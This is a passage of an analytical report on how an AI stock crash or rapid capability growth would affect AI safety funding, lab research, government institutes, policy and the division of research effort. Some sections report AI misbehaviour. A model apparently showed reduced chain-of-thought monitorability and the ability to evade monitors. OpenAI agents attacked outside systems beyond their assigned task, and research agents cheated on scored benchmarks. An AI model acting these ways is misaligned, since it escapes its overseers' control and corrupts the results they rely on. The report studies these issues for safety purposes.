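| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Main donor co-founded Facebook and invested early in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Depends on the donors it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Also invests for profit in its areas of interest |
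| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | Takes no money from major AI companies or their staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Both donors made their money in technology |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | Varies |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided 72% of the 2025 total and expected to provide 54% in 2026. Its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, so not all of it will go to AI safety. By 1 November, the grants in its public database and the large grants Manifund found elsewhere totaled about $527 million.

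Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, believed in 2024 that Good Ventures still held shares in Facebook's parent company, Meta. The couple moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a fall in Anthropic's shares would reduce Coefficient's safety grants. When Coefficient and Good Ventures invest in AI companies, they now donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so a fall in those shares would hurt that charity rather than Coefficient's grants.

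An organisation with several funders can still depend on one industry. The research group FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters were Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and a fund backed by the AI labs' industry body. The first three rely on fortunes from Facebook, Skype and Google respectively. Moskovitz, whose Facebook fortune funds Coefficient, is also a new donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, providing $29 million of its $63 million main round in 2026.

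### Anthropic's pledges

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised far more than all of this. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of $3.7 billion for each founder, which put the pledge at about $21 billion. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported stakes of roughly 1.8% each at a valuation of $380 billion, which implies a pledge of $38 billion. At November's offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion.

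The company has also promised 5% of its stock, nearly 850 million shares, to a new Public Benefit Fund. It has reserved another 550 million shares to match employees' donations, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, values the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion.

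Together with the founders' pledge, that comes to about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the company. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 20%, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. Anthropic's share price rebounded by half between its low on 25 November and 1 December, adding about $110 billion to the value of the pledges. That increase is 60 times what Manifund's 13 funders expected to give in all of 2026.

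Pledges this large could still transform the field after a severe crash. At a tenth of the offer price, the shares would be worth $25 billion. If donors gave 5% of that to safety research over ten years, the field would receive about $125 million a year, compared with $1.2 billion a year at the full offer price.

Nobody knows what percentage will go to safety. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These donors are also interested in global health and animal welfare. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out that the founders' pledges are voluntary and that the founders can withdraw them.

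Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A crash before then would shrink their donations to safety organisations.

### From share prices to grants

A foundation with $10 billion, 60% of it in AI-linked shares, would lose 30% of its wealth if those shares halved and its other assets held their value. If it gives away 5% of its assets each year, its annual grants would also fall by 30%, from $500 million to $350 million. In a wider sell-off, its other assets would fall too. If they lost 20%, the total loss would be 38%.

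The foundation could instead smooth its spending, for example by setting each year's grants at 70% of the previous year's plus 30% of what the 5% rule would allow. Grants would then fall by only 9% in the first year, to $455 million, and to about $402 million by the third. If share prices recover quickly, the crash will have little effect on its grantees.

New applicants have the most to lose from a fixed payout rate. If the foundation has already promised $300 million of its annual budget to existing grantees, the money left for new grants falls 75%, from $200 million to $50 million.

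A third option is to keep giving $500 million a year and spend down the assets. Ignoring investment returns, the money would last 14 years instead of 20. This would suit a funder who thinks the most important decisions about AI will come within a decade. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the organization wanted to spend faster, partly because it expected much more money from other donors.

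Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy known as mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the shares should rise just as safety work becomes more urgent. If AI disappoints, the donors have less money but more time. The hedge fails if share prices collapse while models keep improving, because donors would then have the least money when safety work is most urgent. This could happen if, for example, competition from open-weight models destroyed the labs' profits.

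Safety funders had not visibly cut back by 1 November. Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which several donors share a panel of evaluators, originally planned a first round of $15–25 million and now expects to distribute about $45 million. But the worst falls in AI shares came later that month, and most of the year's large grants resulted from earlier decisions.

### The FTX precedent

AI safety has already lost a major donor in a crash. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. He had been one of the main funders of effective altruism. His foundation's Future Fund had launched in February 2022 with AI safety among its priorities. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and many promised grants went unpaid.

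The fall in funding did lasting damage because people had made plans that depended on the money. Some had left well-paid jobs to start safety organisations. When funding fell back, more people were competing for it than before the boom. For example, if funding doubles, the number of applicants doubles in response, and funding then halves, the average applicant gets half as much as at the start. Nobody has counted how many careers this affected.

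A fall in AI shares would probably do less harm than FTX's failure did. Bankman-Fried's fortune disappeared within days, but a donor whose shares lose half their value still has money to give. Todd expected a smaller funding shortage than the one that followed FTX. But he was writing before Anthropic's pledges became so large, and pledges of that size tempt organisations to hire before the money arrives. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but in AI safety one funder still expects to provide more than half of the money.

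### When a lab runs short of cash

AI labs employ many safety researchers and give them access to models that outsiders cannot study. Anthropic keeps its safety research inside the business because it considers the work commercially useful, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The research therefore depends on the company's finances, and the Public Benefit Fund is not meant to protect it.

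Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's listing documents warn it may need more financing "sooner than expected". A lab that has promised to pay for compute for years cannot easily reduce that bill, but it can cut staff or use more of its chips to serve paying customers. For example, a lab might use 60 of every 100 chips for research, including six for safety research. If it moved 20 of those 60 chips to serving customers and spread the cut evenly across research, safety research would lose a third of its compute.

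If labs cut safety research after a correction, they might not cut all of it equally. Customers pay for models that follow instructions reliably and refuse dangerous requests, so labs have a commercial reason to protect that work. Research on the risks of future systems brings in no revenue soon and would be easier to postpone. This argument is based on incentives, as no lab is known to have cut safety work because of the autumn sell-off.

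Even a well-funded lab may give safety research too little compute, because the allocation can depend more on how much its leaders value the research than on how much money the lab has. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

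A shortage of cash would also make it harder to delay a release. Suppose a new model would add 20% to a lab's annualized revenue of $50 billion. Delaying its release by two months for more safety testing would cost the lab about $1.7 billion in revenue. That is about 3% of the lab's reserves if it has $50 billion, but about 33% if it has only $5 billion.

Anthropic has some protection from impatient shareholders. Its seven founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board. Neither arrangement would stop suppliers from demanding payment. Employees might also press for a release, since much of their wealth is in the company's shares. An August article in Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked job candidates in interviews how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero.

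A bust could reduce competitive pressure on the labs that survived it. If several rivals ran out of money, the remaining labs would lose fewer customers by taking longer over their tests.

### Public institutes

Government institutes do not depend on share prices for their funding. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and funds outside research, and the US has a counterpart called CAISI. Their priorities can change without a financial shock. Both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, during the investment boom, as their governments put more emphasis on security and economic competitiveness.

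A recession would reduce tax revenue and make public budgets harder to defend. Ministers might also lose interest in testing a technology that voters had come to see as a failed investment. But governments usually set budgets a year or more ahead, so cuts would take time. A government could also choose to spend more while private money was scarce. No AI institute has been through a crash, so these are only guesses.

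The UK institute has one direct link to the industry through its Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to Manifund, the fund's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. If these companies stopped contributing to such funds, taxpayers would have to replace the money or researchers would receive less.

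### Cheaper chips and more researchers

Safety researchers could gain from a glut of computing capacity. Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton, argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) that three-year-old chips at "firesale prices" would not help newcomers challenge the big companies, which can afford the latest hardware. Safety groups have less need for the latest hardware because they can run many experiments with open-weight models on older chips.

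Salaries limit how much safety research groups gain from cheaper compute. Suppose a group spends $4 million a year on staff and $1 million on compute. Its funding then falls by 30%, to $3.5 million, and the price of compute halves. The group can keep the same amount of compute for $500,000, which leaves $3 million for staff, a quarter less than before. Even if compute were free, the group would have $500,000 less for staff than it had before the cut.

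A correction might make it easier for AI safety groups to hire, because labs would be cutting jobs and their shares would be a less attractive part of employees' pay. But safety groups would need money to hire, and after FTX collapsed there were more researchers than the available funding could support.

Funders could benefit from hiring too. Before the sell-off, the field was short of people who could judge grant proposals. Coefficient, by far the largest funder, had only 43 grant staff on its AI teams. Kumar Garg, president of the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If donors already have too few people to assess proposals for all their money, losing some of it will do less harm than one would expect from the percentage lost.

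### Whether a crash would buy time

More time could help safety research more than any of these gains. If compute grew half as fast, AI systems that can do month-long tasks might arrive in 27 months instead of 14. The table assumes that the field has 1,000 researchers and loses 30% of them in a crash.

| | Time to the milestone | Researchers | Work done before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 14 months | 1,000 | 1,170 researcher-years |
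| Crash, compute grows as before | 14 months | 700 | 820 researcher-years |
| Crash, compute growth halves | 27 months | 700 | 1,580 researcher-years |

If the crash slows compute growth, the smaller safety field does 35% more work before the milestone than it would have without a crash. It would have to lose almost half its researchers to cancel out the benefit of the delay. If investors lose money but the hyperscalers keep building, the field does 30% less work and gets no extra time.

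The first year or two after a correction are the most dangerous, because grants can fall within months while companies will still receive many of the chips they have already ordered. Todd has suggested that the effects of a cut in investment might not appear for a couple of years. He has also become less confident that investment would hold up in a crash, because debt now pays for more of it. The table also treats every year of research as equally useful, although some safety problems may be impossible to study until more capable models exist.

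### Influence over policy

A crash could make politicians take warnings about AI less seriously. Todd wrote in 2024 that people who had warned about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. Rules would then be harder to pass for some years. He did not think this reaction would be rational, since a fall in share prices is weak evidence about how dangerous AI will become.

In *Bubble Politics*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht similarly argues that politicians who think a bubble has burst will trust experts on frontier AI less, even if the technology is still improving. Most of these experts earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others expected, and politicians will remember those predictions. He thinks safety policy is especially vulnerable because neither the right nor the left is a natural supporter. Many on the right dislike regulation, and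 many on the left doubt that AI will be as powerful as Silicon Valley claims.

Leicht expects populists to benefit instead, with crackdowns that have little to do with the most serious risks. He advises experts who made bold predictions to keep quiet for a while after a crash, because clarifying those predictions would only remind people of them. He also sees a possible benefit if policymakers stop judging AI by its latest products, since some of the greatest risks come from systems that labs use internally.

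Some campaigners for stricter rules see a crash as their best opportunity. They argue that executives would be busy saving their companies and have less influence over politicians. Artists, environmentalists and workers who already oppose AI companies could join safety groups in demanding product liability, limits on compute and stronger protection for workers. These campaigners concede that rules aimed at extreme future risks would become harder to pass, because the public would doubt that systems that dangerous were coming.

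Both sides expect a crash to help general restrictions on AI companies and hurt rules about catastrophic risk. They disagree about whether the overall effect would make people safer. Both sides base these opinions on reasoning rather than data.

The events of autumn 2026 offer only a weak test. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reported that the Democrats' midterm wins were likely to bring more regulation. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers, quoted in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026), said the result showed that American voters "are not fans of artificial intelligence" and pointed to the many local ballot measures restricting data centres.

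This looks like the populist turn that Leicht predicted and the opportunity that campaigners hoped for, but it came too early for the crash to have caused it. The Nasdaq had been falling for only four weeks when people voted, and the steepest losses came afterwards. Investors sold partly because they expected new restrictions, so politics was affecting share prices at least as much as the reverse. The federal government had not changed course either. Around 19 November, President Trump said that the US opposed "globalist regulation" of AI.

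There is little sign yet of the loss of credibility that Todd and Leicht fear. Models were still improving during the sell-off, which made it harder to dismiss people who had predicted rapid progress. A slump that followed a year of disappointing models would test Todd and Leicht's argument much better.

Company lobbying has probably not become much weaker either, because it costs very little compared with data centres and Anthropic had just raised a record sum. Some of that lobbying supports regulation. Anthropic has given money to the political group Public First Action to promote export controls on chips and rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its much larger Public Benefit Fund is not allowed to pay for lobbying or political contributions, so campaigns for safety laws would have to find other donors.

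The restrictions that voters backed in November apply to buildings. They could give safety researchers more time if they slowed the growth of compute, but they do not require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

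## AI safety research under rapid capability gains

If AI investment leads to rapid capability gains, safety researchers will probably have more money and computing power but less time to use them. Donors who hold AI shares would be richer, and labs could pay for more experiments. But each new model would arrive sooner, and delaying one would cost its developer more.

### Less time for each finding

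A safety study can be out of date by the time it is published. If a project takes nine months from first experiment to publication and the time horizon doubles every four months, the best models at publication will handle tasks almost five times as long as those the best models handled at the start. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A team that needed three months to examine one of them would be describing a model that Google had already replaced.

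New models can make safety research outdated, including research on monitoring models' reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Researchers read it, or have another model read it, to catch plans that the final answer would not reveal. A mid-2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called this method valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. About a year later, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and found "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

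OpenAI concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do rather than what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. A model can therefore break restrictions less often while researchers become less able to detect when it does. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects monitorability and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) to limit progress in the near term, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

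Rapid growth also makes waiting more expensive. If a lab's revenue were growing at Anthropic's recent rate of 47% a quarter, a delay that set it back six weeks would leave revenue about 16% lower than without the delay for as long as the growth continued. At Anthropic's October run rate, that is $13 billion a year. The real loss would be smaller, because a lab can keep winning customers with its existing models.

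### Automating safety research

AI systems that help build their successors might also help make those successors safe. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment, because the field has far more promising ideas than people to test them. They built AI agents to work on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

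In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried a similar approach on ten known problems, including deception, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open-weight model.

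Each agent read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It shared the result with the other four agents and tried again, stopping when the scores no longer improved or after 48 hours. The agents could not copy a stronger model's behaviour or train on the test questions.

Three to five public benchmarks measured each problem. The score for one benchmark was:

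share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

Raising a benchmark score from 60% to 90% closes 75% of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closes three gaps by 80%, 80% and 10% scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

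For each of the ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in almost every test with Petri, an automated audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

### The comparison with human researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, covering seven of the ten problems. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience and had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team implemented. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

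Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest between agents and people, because only the agents could revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three points, the highest score would be roughly eight points too high. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the human results there were easy to beat. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might also have had stronger ideas.

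The experiment shows that automated search is cheap. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the chip on which it trained other models, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best ones.

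A lab would eventually want to use one model to align a more capable successor. In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours of automated work, the unfinished version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The unfinished version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten problems, so the result does not show that 60 hours of automated work can nearly replace the full process.

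### Problems without a reliable score

The first post about the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which researchers already know how to measure. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a very capable model is concealing what it knows, or for failures that have not yet appeared.

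Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 fixes, of which 100 work. A good test approves 95 of the 100 that work and 9 of the 900 that don't, so about 9% of the approved fixes are useless. If people have to rely on their own judgement and wrongly approve 40% of the bad fixes, almost four-fifths of the approved fixes are useless. Producing more proposals does not improve either percentage and gives people more to check.

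*Can we safely automate alignment research* therefore favours starting with experimental work, where agents can get feedback from results. The agents could use this work to test and improve the methods people use to judge AI-produced research, before anyone relied on those methods for harder questions. The plan becomes riskier if the agents might be scheming, that is, pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims. Their mistakes would then be deliberate, and the most dangerous ones might be the hardest to find.

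Agents also cheat on problems that do have scores. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) and excluded them. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor looked for cheating by reading the agents' chains of thought, so it would be less effective if newer models' reasoning were harder to monitor.

Safety research may also speed up less than capability research because its experiments take longer. In 48 hours, an agent can complete at most 96 training runs that take 30 minutes each. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on a task for two days, the agent can test one method in those 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could fall behind capability for this reason.

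As in capability research, the work that AI cannot speed up would limit the overall gain. Suppose researchers spend half their time on problems with reliable scores, and AI makes that half ten times as fast. If the field needs both halves, it would move only 1.8 times as fast overall, roughly matching the 1.9-fold acceleration in capability that METR measured at Anthropic. If only a fifth of the work had reliable scores, the field would move 1.2 times as fast.

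### Whether labs wait for safety work

Developers could give safety researchers more time by slowing down. But in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

OpenAI paused training of Astra that summer for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. It also stopped many other projects involving Astra until it could move them to more secure systems, and said it would move safety and alignment work first. Such a pause helps safety researchers because they can continue while other work waits.

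After OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including Australian government websites, the company paused training and internal evaluation to improve its protections. It announced more powerful models in the following months, according to Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza*. OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. By early December, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2.

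Anthropic, too, announced a delay on 30 November, moving pretraining (the first large stage of training) of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It said it would wait longer if necessary. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Earlier that month it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

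The companies have been willing to pause for weeks, and in one case to give up a product, but they decided for themselves when to resume. If a six-week pause delayed capability gains by the full six weeks, the best model's time horizon would be about a fifth shorter on any given date, assuming it doubles every four months. A rival that kept going could soon overtake the lab that paused.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

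In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for all the leading labs to slow down. He was concerned that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which was unrelated to their assigned task. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments.

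Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He sees less value in the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour that now worries researchers.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, with a possible extension.

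If a lab builds a new model every three months and each one helps build the next, waiting 14 days before using each new model lengthens the cycle by 15%. A 60-day wait lengthens it by two-thirds, and a 90-day wait doubles it. The lab could use older models in the meantime, so progress would slow by less than this. The wait would matter most if each new model were much better at research than the one it replaced.

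### Objections to slowing down

Opponents of a slowdown worry most about losing the race to another country. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, China called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

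Amodei says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. The extra year or two he considers so valuable would use up all of it, unless China also slowed down or chip export controls held it back. His larger goal therefore depends on the part of his plan that governments have been least willing to accept.

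Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it down. He also expects rules for frontier labs to favour companies that can afford the most lawyers, as Freedom Bunker reports. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown but doubted that research would slow. He said companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not prevent accidents inside a lab or stop a model from helping to build its successor.

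Others suspect a commercial motive. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a race costing billions may not be a good sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his first proposal. An industry-wide slowdown could save the leading labs money and protect their position, but that does not make the safety argument wrong.

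Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, rejects a complete halt partly because he expects AI to speed up medical research.

Some critics think Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safety practices but also pushes them to build superintelligence faster, and that even its safety standards are far from adequate.

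### How to divide research effort

Safety researchers have to choose projects without knowing how fast AI capabilities will advance. Practical work, such as better monitoring of current models, can help within months but may soon be out of date. Basic research, such as studying how models form goals, takes longer and might come too late if progress is fast, though its results might be useful for decades.

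Suppose the chance of fast progress is 40%. The invented numbers below show how much the field would reduce risk if everyone did the same kind of work.

| | Fast progress (40%) | Slow progress (60%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical work only | 10 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Basic work only | 2 | 12 | 8.0 |

If doubling the effort doubled the result, everyone should do basic work unless the chance of fast progress exceeded 50%, in which case everyone should do practical work. A mixed programme would always put some of the effort into the less useful kind of work.

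Research usually has diminishing returns, however, because people pursue the best ideas first. Suppose the result grows with the square root of effort, so half the field achieves 71% of what the whole field would. If P and B are the expected values of practical and basic work, the best share for practical work is:

P² ÷ (P² + B²)

With P at 6.4 and B at 8.0, this comes to 39%. The mixed programme's expected value is 10.2, which is 28% higher than for basic work alone. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

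| Assumption | Best share for practical work |
|---|---|
| Original example | 39% |
| The chance of fast progress is 75% | 78% |
| All safety work is worth twice as much if progress is fast | 58% |
| AI helps finish more basic work in time, raising its value under fast progress from 2 to 8 | 27% |
| Agents do half of the practical work if progress is fast, so people add only 5 | 23% |

Which safety research people should do depends on how likely fast progress is and on what AI can do for that research. If agents take over the work that can be scored reliably, people should spend more time on problems that can't be, even if they expect fast progress. If fast progress is also much more dangerous than slow progress, the case for practical work becomes stronger again.

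These proportions apply to the whole field, so an individual researcher does not have to divide their own time the same way. If 80% of researchers in the original example already did practical work, one more person would add 2.5 times as much by doing basic work instead. Someone more than 2.5 times as productive at practical work would still add more by doing practical work.
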